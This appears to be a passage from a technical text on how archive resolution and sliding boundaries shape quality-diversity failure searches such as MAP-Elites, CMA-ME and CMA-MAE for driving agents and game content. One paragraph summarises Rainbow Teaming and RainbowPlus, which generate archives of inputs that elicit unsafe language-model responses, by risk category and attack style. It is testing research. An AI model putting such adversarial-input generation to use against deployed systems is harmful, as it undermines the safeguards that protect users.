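A search finds fewer failures than it makes runs. If one scenario in ten produces a failure, finding 800 failures takes 8,000 scenarios, and running each scenario four times to average out chance takes 32,000 runs.

To see how many cells 800 failures would fill, suppose first that they scatter evenly and independently over *K* cells. One failure misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/*K*, so *n* failures all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*. The cell holds at least one failure in the remaining cases. Adding this up over all the cells gives:

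expected filled cells = *K* × (1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*)

The table applies this to 800 failures on five grids. The last column shows the result if all the failures are scattered evenly over one quarter of the cells.

| Grid | Cells | Filled, even scatter | Share of failures kept | Filled, scatter over a quarter of the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 10,000 | 769 | 96% | 685 |
| 50 by 50 | 2,500 | 685 | 86% | 451 |
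| 20 by 20 | 400 | 346 | 43% | 100 |
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 100 | 13% | 25 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 25 | 3% | about 6 |

On the finest grid, only about 31 of the 800 failures lose their place to another, so the count is close to the number of failures in the log. The coarsest grid is saturated, since its 25 cells would be nearly full after 100 failures and the other 700 would add almost nothing to the count. The same 800 failures can therefore give a count of 25 or 769, even though they are evenly scattered and form no groups. A grid is informative only when the number of filled cells is well below both the number of failures and the number of cells that can be filled.

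Real failures cluster, so they fill fewer cells than evenly scattered failures would. When failures land independently, even scatter gives the highest expected number of filled cells, because moving failures from a sparse cell to a crowded one makes the sparse cell more likely to stay empty and hardly changes the crowded cell's chance of being filled. Clustering has a small effect on a very fine grid and a large effect on a medium one (last column). A search that aims at empty cells can fill more cells than the formula predicts.

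DeepHyperion's results show how strongly failures can cluster. On a map of the car's average position in the lane against the variation of its steering angle, each run found 183 misbehaviours on average. The map has 25 intervals per axis, or 625 cells. Misbehaviours scattered uniformly at random would fill about 159 of them, but the actual ones filled 53.4. Unreachable cells explain only part of the gap, because the search put tests, failing or not, in 111.8 cells, and 183 misbehaviours scattered at random over just those would fill about 90.

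The choice of axes also changes how many cells contain misbehaviours. Zohdinasab and colleagues tested the driving model with five pairs of axes. Each pair yielded between 140 and 213 misbehaviours per run, but the number of cells containing them was as low as 10.5 for one pair, compared with 53.4 for lane position and steering. Each pair guided its own search, so the difference also reflects which roads each search tried.

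Counting filled cells instead of misbehaviours also reduced DeepHyperion's advantage over DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs with different outcomes. In the same simulator, DeepJanus found 5.2 misbehaviours per run. DeepHyperion found 35 times as many, but they filled only about ten times as many cells. The smaller ratio is more useful because many of the extra misbehaviours were close to one another in the descriptor space.

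Slow evaluations sometimes limit the number of cells. Mouret and Clune had to run every evaluation on a real, flexible robot arm to map its reach, so they used a single axis with 64 cells and a few hundred evaluations.

### Cells that hold several tests

A tester who wants to know how often the agent fails in each cell needs several tests per cell, so the grid must be coarser. Zohdinasab and colleagues computed the share of tests that failed in each cell, with a confidence interval. They marked a cell as a dangerous combination only if the share exceeded 0.8 and the lower end of the interval exceeded 0.65. If they used a 95% interval, a cell where every test fails needs at least eight tests to qualify. With a budget of 800 tests, at most 100 cells could then qualify.

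In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used DeepHyperion's search to join failure maps from two driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. Simulators often disagree about whether a car fails, and the researchers hoped that failures in both would better predict failures on a third system, a detailed simulation that stood in for a real 1:16 scale car.

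Biagiola and colleagues mapped tests by the number of turns in the road and its sharpest curvature. They ran the search five times per driving model and simulator and put the tests from all runs on one map, with each axis running from the lowest to the highest value in any run. They then ran each simulator's tests in the other simulator. This gave two maps with the same roads in the same cells, showing the share of tests that failed in each cell. They multiplied the two shares to make the joint map.

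A driving model called Dave-2 failed in the Udacity simulator but never in BeamNG on roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, so the joint value for the two simulators was 0. It also never failed on those roads in the simulation of the scale car. On roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it failed every test in both simulators and half of them on the scale car. For this version of Dave-2, the joint map's correlation with the scale car's map was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG alone and 0.58 for Udacity alone. The joint map had the highest correlation in four of six comparisons.

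Multiplying hides any failure that appears in only one simulator. Biagiola and colleagues accept this because tests on real cars are expensive and they want to use them on likely failures. A tester who wants a complete list of faults would keep both maps. Wider cells are also more likely to count as failures on the scale car's map, because they hold more tests and Biagiola and colleagues counted a cell as a failure if any test in it failed.

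### Named categories as axes

An axis can also be a list of names. In the football archive, the third axis lists the reference players: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs that come with the game. Such an axis has no range or width, so the tester decides what counts as different by choosing what to list.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) uses two axes of categories to build an archive of inputs that cause a language model to give unsafe responses. One axis lists ten categories of risk and the other lists ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells with one entry each. The program first chooses a cell, favouring those with weak entries, and then writes an input for it. The cell is therefore only the program's target, and a separate check must establish whether the input fits it. Categories, unlike intervals, can also overlap. For example,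 the list includes both fraud and criminal planning, but fraud is a kind of criminal planning.

With only 100 cells and 2,000 iterations, the search filled all 100 cells for each of the four models in the main comparison, so we cannot tell from the number of entries which model was weaker. About 92 entries actually worked for two of the models, and about 98 for the other two. Replacing the ten risks with 100 specific harmful behaviours produced 1,000 entries, because the list was ten times longer.

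*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed this cap. It kept the same kinds of axes but let each cell store every entry that scored above a threshold of 0.6. In one comparison, its archive ended with 10,418 entries, or about 104 per cell, compared with 100 entries for the earlier method. The number of entries therefore depends mainly on the threshold, the length of the run and the filter that removes similar entries, rather than on the grid. The program generated 20 candidates in each of 1,000 iterations and kept about half of them, so a longer run would probably have produced more entries.

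The extra entries may not be extra faults. Dang and colleagues report that the wording of their entries was about as varied as the earlier method's, but they measured this using only the best entry per cell, because comparing all the entries would have taken too much computation. Their result therefore does not show how much the 10,418 entries differ from one another. An archive like this suits a tester who wants many examples for each category, for instance to train on. To count distinct failures, the tester still has to group the entries within each cell.

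### Starting coarse and subdividing

A tester who cannot choose between a coarse and a fine grid can use both in turn. Mouret and Clune begin with large cells, so that the search spreads evenly over the map, and divide them into smaller cells after a set number of evaluations. They used this version of MAP-Elites in all their experiments, although they kept the grid for the robot arm at 64 cells throughout.

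Their experiment on small neural networks had the longest schedule. It lists a starting size of 16 by 16 cells, followed by these changes over 10,000 iterations of 2,000 evaluations each:

| From iteration | Grid | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 by 64 | 4,096 |
| 1,250 | 128 by 128 | 16,384 |
| 2,500 | 256 by 256 | 65,536 |
| 5,000 | 512 by 512 | 262,144 |

The change from 16 by 16 to 64 by 64 divides every cell into sixteen, and each later change divides every cell into four. Each elite moves into one of the new cells. If the program carries over only the elites, dividing each cell into four cuts coverage to a quarter, and failures missing from the coarse grid stay missing. In the example of ten invented failures, the six elites on the 5 by 5 grid would fill six cells of a 10 by 10 grid. D1, B2 and B3 would still be missing, although D1's new cell is empty. A tester who has logged every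 run can refile the whole log at each change. The 10 by 10 grid then starts with nine filled cells and includes fault D.

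## How resolution changes what the search finds

Cell width affects which failures the search finds as well as how many the tester counts, because it determines which scenarios become parents.

### Parents and the budget

With a single cell, MAP-Elites would keep one failure and try repeatedly to make it worse. With cells so small that no two scenarios shared one, it would keep every scenario and choose parents from them with equal probability, so severity would have no influence on the search. Real grids lie between these extremes. The table below shows how resolution would change the choice of the next parent if a search drew it from the ten invented failures.

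| | 2 by 2 | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | 50 by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking C1, the most severe failure | 25% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Chance of picking D1, the only failure of fault D | 0% | 0% | 11% | 10% |
| Mean severity of a parent | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the coarsest grid, the search returns to severe failures most often but never selects fault D as a parent. The finest grid includes fault D, and the mean for that grid, 0.75, is the mean of all ten failures.

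Having more elites also means fewer children for each. In the bottle-reaching test described earlier, MAP-Elites filled about 1,590 cells with a budget of 10,000 runs, so each elite had about six children on average. If the grid had had a tenth as many cells and the search had filled the same share of them, each elite would have had about 62.

Finer cells also shift the choice of parents toward crowded regions. Suppose a log holds 1,000 failures, with 900 in a square covering 1% of the descriptor space and 100 scattered over the rest. If the square lines up with the grid, the formula for expected filled cells gives the following archives.

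| Grid | Elites in the crowded square | Elites elsewhere | Share of parents from the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 1 | 63 | 2% |
| 100 by 100 | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 861 | 100 | 90% |

A coarse grid limits how many parents any one region can supply, but a very fine grid hardly does, so most of the search budget goes to variations on failures that the search already finds easily.

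### Robot gaits on small grids

Samuelsen and Glette (2018), in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, compared grids with 5, 7 and 9 intervals per axis on four simulated robots. Three robots had four legs, with 6, 9 and 10 joints, and one had six legs and 14 joints. The axes were turning rate and forward speed, with the same ranges on every grid, and MAP-Elites searched for a good gait in each cell. Each run had 20,000 evaluations, or 800 per cell on the smallest grid and 247 on the largest.

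Samuelsen and Glette counted one run as better than another only if it was at least as good on both coverage and the mean score of its elites, and better on at least one. They then subtracted each grid's chance of losing from its chance of winning. The difference was 17 percentage points in favor of the 5 by 5 grid over the 7 by 7 grid, 26 in favor of the 5 by 5 grid over the 9 by 9 grid, and 15 in favor of the 7 by 7 grid over the 9 by 9 grid.

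The smallest grid did not perform best in every case, and its coverage was especially poor on the four-legged robot with six joints. The size of the random changes to each gait mattered more than the grid. Larger changes raised coverage but lowered the mean score.

These results are weaker evidence about the search than they seem, because Samuelsen and Glette measured each run on its own grid. Coarse cells are easier to fill, and each elite is the best of more candidates, so coverage and mean score would tend to favour the small grid even if all three searches had produced identical logs. Separating the effect of resolution on the search from its effect on the measurement would require refiling all the logs on one common grid, or finding a change that refiling could not produce.

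### Children that stay in their parent's cell

Dilution favours coarse cells, but fine cells help the search keep small steps toward unexplored regions. A child slightly milder than its parent survives only if it leaves the parent's cell. On a coarse grid, such a child may move part of the way toward an unexplored region but stay in that cell, so the search discards it and the next child has to start from the old position.

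The linear projection benchmark shows this clearly. A candidate is a list of 100 or 1,000 numbers, and the two descriptor axes are the sums of its first and second halves. Each number can contribute at most 5.12 in either direction, and its contribution shrinks if it goes beyond that limit. Random lists nearly always land near the middle of the map, and a list reaches a corner only if almost all its numbers are near the limit. A failure descriptor that sums or averages many small settings would have the same problem.

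In these experiments, MAP-Elites adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number. Each sum of 500 numbers therefore shifts by about 11 (0.5 × √500), on an axis that is 5,120 long. On a 100 by 100 grid, a cell is 51.2 wide, so a typical step covers about a fifth of it. With the earlier formula for the chance that two points share a cell, averaged over the random steps, the chance that a child lands outside its parent's cell is roughly:

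| Grid | Lists of 100 numbers | Lists of 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by 100 | 76% | 32% |
| 200 by 200 | 92% | 57% |
| 500 by 500 | 99% | 88% |

With 100 numbers, most children already leave the parent's cell on the coarsest of these grids, so finer cells can do little to help more children leave and mainly weaken selection. With 1,000 numbers, a finer grid nearly triples the share of children that leave.

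### A search that follows changes in the archive

Some algorithms depend more on the grid because they also use it to choose which direction to search in. CMA-ME combines the archive of MAP-Elites with the shifting distribution of CMA-ES. It draws a batch of candidates from that distribution, 36 in the experiments below. Candidates that land in empty cells rank first, ordered by score. Those that land in filled cells come next, ordered by how far they exceed the elite there. CMA-ME then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the top-ranked candidates. If a whole batch fails to change the archive, the original version restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

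Candidates are ranked by how much they improve on their cell's elite, so the reward for any one cell can vanish quickly. If a cell's elite scores 0.3 out of 100 and a new candidate scores 99, the improvement is 98.7 and the distribution moves toward that candidate. If a candidate in the next batch scores 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, and the distribution tends to move away from the best region found so far. On a coarse grid, one good candidate lowers the reward across a large area of descriptor space. If the grid had 25 times as many cells, the same candidate would lower the reward in only one of the 25 smaller cells covering that area.

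*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) reports that CMA-ME did badly on the linear projection in experiments with a 100 by 100 grid and lists of 1,000 numbers. The paper that introduced CMA-ME had reported that it beat MAP-Elites on this problem, but on a 500 by 500 grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis repeated the comparison on the finer grid and included a variant of MAP-Elites, here called MAP-Elites (line), that also moves each child a random distance along the line between two elites. The table gives coverage, with the approximate number of filled cells in brackets.

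| Search | 100 by 100 | 500 by 500 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.17% (117) | 2.86% (7,150) |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 14.32% (1,432) | 5.82% (14,550) |
| CMA-ME | 1.21% (121) | 7.74% (19,350) |

CMA-ME only matched MAP-Elites on the coarse grid and was far behind the line variant of MAP-Elites, but it beat both on the fine grid. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute this change to restarts. On the coarse grid, whole batches often failed to change the archive, so CMA-ME kept restarting with plain random noise around one elite, which is nearly what MAP-Elites does. On the fine grid, the candidates fell into different cells and it restarted less often.

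Some of the differences in this table must come from a change in the search itself. Each coarse cell contains exactly 25 fine cells, so refiling the same results on the fine grid can never raise coverage, because an empty coarse cell becomes 25 empty fine ones. The coverage of CMA-ME and MAP-Elites rose, so both must have reached more of the map when they ran on the fine grid. If the results of the fine CMA-ME run were refiled on the 100 by 100 grid, they would cover at least 7.74% of it, more than six times what CMA-ME covered when it searched on that grid.

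The fall for MAP-Elites (line) is harder to interpret. Its 14,550 fine cells could lie in as few as 582 coarse cells or in far more than 1,432, so the search may have become worse, or it may have found widely spread but sparse results, which score low on a fine grid.

### Five searches at one resolution

*Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2023) introduced CMA-MAE, an algorithm that depends less on the grid, and compared it with the others. The table gives coverage on a 100 by 100 grid, averaged over 20 runs. In the first three columns, the candidates are lists of 100 numbers, the descriptor is a linear projection of the list, and each column uses a different score. The sphere score falls off smoothly from a single best list, the Rastrigin score has many local peaks, and the flat score is the same for every list within the limits. In the last column, the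 candidates are postures of an arm with 100 joints, the descriptor is the position of its gripper, and the score rises as the joint angles become more similar.

| Search | Sphere | Rastrigin | Flat | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.80% | 47.88% | 47.07% | 74.09% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 60.42% | 56.51% | 52.20% | 75.61% |
| CMA-ME, matched settings | 42.82% | 53.09% | 34.54% | 75.89% |
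| CMA-ME, original settings | 55.11% | 53.01% | 51.11% | 76.13% |
| CMA-MAE | 83.31% | 80.46% | 79.29% | 79.24% |

CMA-MAE led on every benchmark, and on the arm it came close to filling the 80.24% of cells that the gripper can reach. The order of the others depends on the settings. The "matched settings" remove the rule that restarts CMA-ME when a batch changes nothing, and also change how it selects candidates, so that CMA-ME and CMA-MAE differ only in how they rank candidates. This tests the ranking cleanly, but it also makes CMA-ME look worse than MAP-Elites on the sphere at this resolution, whereas CMA-ME does better than MAP-Elites with its original settings.

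Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran the searches at 25 resolutions and plotted the final QD score, divided by the total number of cells so that grids of different sizes could be compared. Both versions of MAP-Elites did worse as the resolution rose, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute to the larger number of elites to vary. CMA-ME did worse as the resolution fell, and CMA-MAE scored about the same throughout.

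With lists of 1,000 numbers, MAP-Elites improved on the linear projection as the grid became finer, as it had in 2021, but still declined on the arm. The chances of leaving a cell calculated above explain the linear projection results. With 100 numbers, children already leave easily and dilution is the main problem, whereas with 1,000, being stuck is the larger problem. MAP-Elites (line) did best at 100 by 100 and worse on coarser and finer grids. These later runs are weak evidence, since there was only one for each combination of algorithm and resolution.

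### Thresholds that rise gradually

CMA-MAE changes one part of CMA-ME. Each cell has a threshold *t*, separate from the score of its elite. All thresholds start at the same low value. When a candidate with score *f* lands in a cell, its improvement is *f* − *t*. If *f* is greater than *t*, the cell accepts the candidate and the threshold moves part of the way toward *f*:

*t* ← (1 − α)*t* + α*f*

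The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves. Suppose a cell's threshold starts at 0, and five candidates in a row land in that cell, each scoring 100.

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CMA-ME | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improvement in CMA-MAE, α = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

The reward for returning to a good region now fades over several visits, so the search can explore the region before moving on. If α is 0, the thresholds never move and CMA-MAE ranks candidates by score alone, as CMA-ES does. If α is 1, it behaves like CMA-ME with matched settings. On the sphere, coverage was 79% at α = 0.001, 83% at 0.01 and 76% at 0.1, but 6% at 0 and 44% at 1, so the exact value mattered much less than avoiding the two extremes.

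This helps failure searches that give every crash the same severity score. Once a cell is full, such a score gives CMA-ME no guidance there, because no later crash can exceed the first. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that if every candidate has the same score, CMA-MAE ranks candidates exactly as a search that prefers the least-visited cells would. Each visit raises a cell's threshold slightly, so the least-visited cells offer the largest improvement. In the flat column above, CMA-MAE reaches 79.29% coverage, against 34.54% for CMA-ME with matched settings.

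In CMA-MAE, a cell accepts any candidate above its threshold, even one milder than the failure already stored there. If the threshold is 0.5 and the cell holds a failure of severity 0.9, a new one of severity 0.6 replaces it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore keep a separate record of the best candidate in each cell, and a tester who wants elites in the sense used here needs the same record.

The starting threshold also acts as a floor, because the search isn't rewarded for exploring regions where every score is below it. With scores from 0 to 100 on the sphere, starting at 40 instead of 0 lowered coverage from 83.5% to 80.1%, and starting at 80 lowered it to 43.9%. A high starting threshold may suit a tester who wants to ignore near misses, but it can also exclude mild failures that would lead the search to severe ones elsewhere.

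### Matching α to the number of cells

The right α depends on the resolution. If a tester divides each cell into four, each new cell receives about a quarter as many candidates, so its threshold rises more slowly unless the tester increases α. Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive the corrected α by requiring the average threshold to be the same on both grids.

Suppose that every candidate scores *C* and every threshold starts at *m*, which is below *C*. Each accepted candidate shrinks the gap between *t* and *C* by a factor of 1 − α, so after *k* accepted candidates:

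*t* = *C* − (*C* − *m*)(1 − α)^*k*

Now let *N* accepted candidates spread evenly over a grid of *M*₁ cells with rate α₁, and the same number over a grid of *M*₂ cells with rate α₂. The cells receive *N*/*M*₁ and *N*/*M*₂ candidates each. The average thresholds are equal if:

(1 − α₁)^(*N*/*M*₁) = (1 − α₂)^(*N*/*M*₂)

Raising both sides to the power *M*₂/*N* removes *N*. With *r* = *M*₂/*M*₁, the ratio of the numbers of cells, this leaves:

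α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)^*r*

The table starts from α = 0.01 at 100 by 100, the setting in the experiments above. The last column gives the number of candidates accepted into a cell before the reward for returning to it halves.

| Grid | Ratio *r* | Matched α | Accepted candidates per cell to halve the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 1/4 | 0.0025 | 276 |
| 100 by 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 200 by 200 | 4 | 0.0394 | 17 |
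| 500 by 500 | 25 | 0.222 | 2.8 |

On each of the four grids, halving the reward everywhere takes about 690,000 accepted candidates. The benchmark runs had 5.4 million candidates, which was enough, but few agent simulators can run anywhere near that many. With 10,000 runs on a 50 by 50 grid, each cell receives four candidates on average. At the matched α of 0.0025, the thresholds would then rise only about 1% of the way to the score, so the search would behave much like CMA-ES, which returns clusters of near-copies.

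The formula corrects for the number of cells but not for the budget, because *N* cancels only if both searches accept equally many candidates. Correcting for both with the same derivation would give an α of about 0.74 for that tester if the search accepted every candidate. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tried no value between 0.1 and 1 on the benchmarks, so 0.74 is at most a starting point for a pilot run. For a more compute-intensive image-generation task, with a fifteenth as many candidates, they used α = 0.1 on a 200 by 200 grid, where the formula gives 0.0394.

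### How far the invariance extends

Fontaine and Nikolaidis say that CMA-MAE is the first quality-diversity algorithm that is invariant to archive resolution, and that the conversion formula guarantees this. But their derivation assumes that every candidate has the same score and that candidates spread evenly over the cells. They only conjecture that the invariance holds for scores with a single smooth peak. The flat curves over 25 resolutions support this conjecture, since neither the sphere nor the arm has a constant score.

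The invariance also fails when the cells are too large relative to the search's steps. When each solution was a list of 1,000 numbers, CMA-MAE's results on the linear projection dropped sharply on grids coarser than 200 by 200. Nearly all the candidates in a batch fell into the same cell, so ranking them gave no information about the search's direction. The results did not drop this way on the arm, where a few joints near the base have a large effect on the gripper. All these benchmarks have two descriptor axes, and a later section covers CMA-MAE with ten.

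The QD score divided by the number of cells stays constant as resolution changes, but the number of elites does not. Coverage of 83.31% on the sphere means 8,331 elites on a 100 by 100 grid and would mean about 208,000 on a 500 by 500 grid. Two testers who ran CMA-MAE on the same agent with matched values of α, one on a 10 by 10 grid and the other on a 50 by 50 grid, could get the same normalised score but report numbers of distinct failures that differ by a factor of 25.

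### Choosing a search method for a given grid

A published ranking of search methods can reverse when the resolution, budget or settings change. For a tester with a 20 by 20 grid, a result from a 500 by 500 grid is weak evidence that CMA-ME will beat MAP-Elites. It's safer to run a short pilot of both methods on the intended grid and on one with two or three times as many intervals per axis. A fair comparison of the two resolutions requires refiling the logs from all four runs on a single grid.

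A tester can search on one grid and count failures on another. On the linear projection, the fine-grid CMA-ME run would have beaten the coarse-grid run even if both had been compared on the coarse grid. When children rarely leave their parent's cell, a tester can search on a fine grid, then count on a grid whose cells separate failures that would need different repairs.

If fewer than about a third of the children in the pilot's log land outside their parent's cell, the search needs narrower cells or larger changes to each scenario. If each elite has only one or two children on average, the search has little chance to improve what it finds, and wider cells would help. When both figures are low, a different cell width can only improve one at the expense of the other, so the tester should try larger changes to each scenario first, and check whether the children of severe failures still fail.

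## Sliding boundaries that follow the distribution of results

All the grids described so far cut each axis into intervals of equal width. When results crowd into a small part of an axis, most of the intervals stay nearly empty, and the few others group together failures that a developer might want to tell apart.

Results crowded in this way on the linear projection benchmark. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CMA-ME, traces the crowding to the Bates distribution. The average of many random settings follows this bell-shaped distribution, which narrows as the number of settings grows. For example, the average of 50 random numbers between 0 and 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 about 99% of the time. If two such averages form the descriptor and each axis has five equal intervals, about 97% of random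 scenarios land in the middle cell. Splitting that cell into 25 would require a grid of 625 equal cells, and only about 3% of random scenarios would land in the other 600.

*Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (Fontaine, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proposed intervals of varying width that each hold the same number of results. On the axes above, five such intervals would have boundaries at about 0.466, 0.490, 0.510 and 0.534. The middle three would together cover 7% of the axis, and the outer two would cover the rest.

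### How the boundaries move

The program starts as MAP-Elites does and adds a queue of recent results. For each new scenario, it does the following:

1. Run the scenario and add the result to the queue, which holds the last ξ results.
2. File the scenario under the current boundaries, by the same rule as MAP-Elites.
3. After every δ scenarios, sort the queue along each axis separately and place new boundaries at evenly spaced percentage marks. With five intervals, the boundaries are the values found 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the sorted list.
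4. File the stored results again under the new boundaries.

The intervals differ in width, so the program finds the right one by binary search, which takes negligible time compared with a simulation. Fontaine and colleagues set δ to 100 and made the queue unlimited, so every result counted toward the boundaries.

With an unlimited queue, the boundaries settle over time. The second recalculation adds 100 results to the first 100, which can move a boundary by up to 50 percentage points of the earlier distribution. The hundredth adds 100 results to 9,900 and can move it by at most one percentage point. With a short queue, the boundaries would never settle because they would keep shifting to match the most recent results.

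The sliding-boundaries method doesn't distinguish failures from other results. If one scenario in ten fails, boundaries computed from every run mostly reflect the distribution of the successful runs. A tester who wants fine cells where the failures are should compute the percentiles from failures only.

### Equal counts on the ten failures

With ten failures and five intervals per axis, each interval holds two failures. In the grid below, the boundaries are the values at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% marks, and each of these values belongs to the interval above it.

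| Offset | Speed 0–0.23 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.31–0.52 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74–1 | | | | B2 (0.8) | B4 (0.6) |
| 0.69–0.74 | | | B1 (0.9) | B3 (0.7) | |
| 0.26–0.69 | | A4 (0.8) | D1 (0.5) | | |
| 0.22–0.26 | A2 (0.9) | | | | |
| 0–0.22 | | A3 (0.6) | | | C1 (1.0) |

Only A1 loses its place, to A2. The next table compares this archive with the earlier 5 by 5 grid.

| | Equal widths | Equal counts |
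|---|---|---|
| Cells held by fault A | 3 | 3 |
| Cells held by fault B | 2 | 4 |
| Cells held by fault C | 1 | 1 |
| Cells held by fault D | 0 | 1 |
| Filled cells | 6 | 9 |
| QD score | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Purity | 90% | 100% |
| Inverse purity | 70% | 50% |

Fault D appears because a speed boundary now falls between A4 and D1, but fault B's four failures are split across four cells. The equal-width 10 by 10 grid gave each fault the same number of cells as the sliding boundaries do, but needed 100 cells to do so. Moving the boundaries therefore had much the same effect as making the whole grid finer, including the extra splitting. One offset interval is only 0.04 wide, so it cannot hold all of fault A, which has a spread of 0.07.

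### Refiling the elites

Fontaine and colleagues do not specify how step 4 treats the elites, and the choice affects how many the archive holds. Refiling only the current elites takes the least computation. If the program held the six elites of the equal-width grid and then switched to the boundaries above, A1 and A2 would share a cell, so the archive would drop A1 and shrink to five elites. As with subdividing a grid, D1, B2 and B3 would stay missing unless the program refiled the whole log, which would give nine elites.

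De Donato, Lanzi and Loiacono (2026) used sliding boundaries to design maps for shooter games in *Procedural Generation of First Person Shooter Maps Using MAP-Elites*. They saw sudden drops in the number of elites and the QD score, and warn that a boundary update can cause these by merging cells. On an equal-width grid with fixed boundaries, neither number can fall as long as severities are non-negative. A tester who sees a dip in a sliding archive's curve should check whether the boundaries were recalculated at that point before looking for a fault in the search.

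### Decks for a card game

Fontaine and colleagues developed the method to search for decks in Hearthstone, a two-player online card game. Each player brings a deck of 30 cards, uses a resource called mana to play them, and tries to reduce the opponent's health to zero. A fixed program played the game while the search varied the deck. The search changed one card in half of new decks, two in a quarter, three in an eighth, and so on. A deck's score was the difference between the players' final health, summed over 200 games.

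The two descriptor axes were the mean and variance of the cards' mana costs. Both can be calculated from the deck list alone, so Fontaine and colleagues could compare the decks that the search tried with the distribution of all possible decks. Most failure searches cannot make this comparison.

The three experiments each ran the search for three kinds of deck, with an aggressive and a cautious style of play for each kind. Each of the 18 runs tried 10,000 decks, for a total of 36 million games. The grid started at 2 by 2 and gained one interval per axis at regular times until it reached 20 by 20, a schedule that had done better than a fixed grid in preliminary tests. Each run therefore tried an average of 25 decks per final cell, and each intermediate grid size lasted for only about 500 decks.

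In the first experiment, the opponents used simple starter decks. The second used the best decks from the first as opponents, and the third changed the strength of some popular cards. The best and average win rates in the archive rose in every run. The search tried decks with most of the possible combinations of average and variance, but in different proportions from the full set of decks. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the strong decks may be in the regions that were overrepresented in the search.

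These experiments show that the method can spread a search over two axes, but not that it does so better than an equal-width grid, because the paper doesn't test one.

A card called Sunwalker was in 99% of the elites for one deck type, even though those elites had different mana costs and sat in different cells. When Fontaine and colleagues weakened Sunwalker and searched again, its share fell to 28.8%. A single fault could similarly account for almost every elite in a failure archive, so the number of filled cells may overstate the number of distinct faults.

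Another card, Explosive Shot, appeared in 83% of the elites for one deck type after they raised its cost, up from 70%. They suggest that the higher cost may have moved decks containing it to a part of the map with less competition. A repair to an agent could similarly shift the descriptors of its remaining failures. To see which failures a repair removed, a tester should freeze the boundaries first, because otherwise the boundaries will shift with the failures.

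### Maps for a shooter game

De Donato and colleagues searched for maps on which two computer-controlled players with different skill settings (15% and 85%) and weapons (a sniper rifle and a shotgun) would be evenly matched. A map scored highest when both players made the same number of kills. Each run started from 20 random maps and generated 4,000 more. It simulated five matches per map and stored the results in a 10 by 10 archive.

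De Donato and colleagues compared four ways of encoding a map, using the map's walkable share and symmetry as axes. One encoding, Spatial-Layout, filled the most cells and had a slightly higher QD score than another, Point-Line. But Point-Line produced maps over the widest range of descriptor values, with up to half of the map walkable. Because the boundaries adapt to each run, the four archives covered different parts of the descriptor space, and the researchers had to redraw them on common axes for comparison.

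The number of filled cells therefore does not indicate which encoding gave more varied maps. Suppose one driving agent fails only at speeds between 0.50 and 0.51, and another fails at every speed from 0 to 1. If the failures are otherwise distributed in the same way, both agents fill the same number of cells in a sliding archive. An equal-width grid with 10 intervals would put all the first agent's failures in one column. Comparing two runs requires a common tessellation, which a later section covers.

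### Where the resolution goes in a failure search

Sliding boundaries give the smallest cells to the failures that the search finds most often, which may be the ones a tester needs least help with. Suppose the search continues from the ten invented failures and finds 90 more from fault A, none with a severity above 0.8 and all within the range of speeds and offsets that fault A already covers. The four boundaries on each axis then all fall inside that range.

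One cell now covers the area from a speed of about 0.26 and an offset of about 0.25 to the far corner of the map. It contains D1 and all four failures of fault B, and B1 becomes its elite. C1 keeps a cell, and fault A can fill the other 23. The number of filled cells has risen from 9 to as many as 25, but the archive has lost fault D, which it held after ten failures. With equal widths, fault A could fill at most four cells.

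This also changes the search, because fault A would supply up to 92% of the parents, compared with at most 57% on the equal-width grid. The children of those parents would mostly be failures of fault A too, which would pull the boundaries still closer together.

Rare failures in the tails are at a disadvantage even without this feedback. Suppose a failure from a fifth fault, E, joins the original ten at speed 0.70, offset 0.15 and severity 0.6. On the equal-width 5 by 5 grid, it has its own cell, next to C1's. With equal counts, even after recalculation, the top speed interval runs from 0.61 to 1, and the new failure shares a cell with C1 and loses to it. Fault D was visible among the ten because it lay beside a crowded region, where the intervals are narrow, but an equally rare fault far from the others falls into a wide cell.

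In the CMA-ME paper, Fontaine and colleagues trace the problem to percentage marks, which describe the results that the search has observed. Those may be distributed very differently from the results that are possible. They suggest that estimating an even division of the true descriptor space could improve both sliding boundaries and Voronoi cells with centres taken from random samples, but they did not test this. Their Hearthstone runs in that paper used a 100 by 100 map with ranges taken from records of human games.

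### Correlated axes and repeated values

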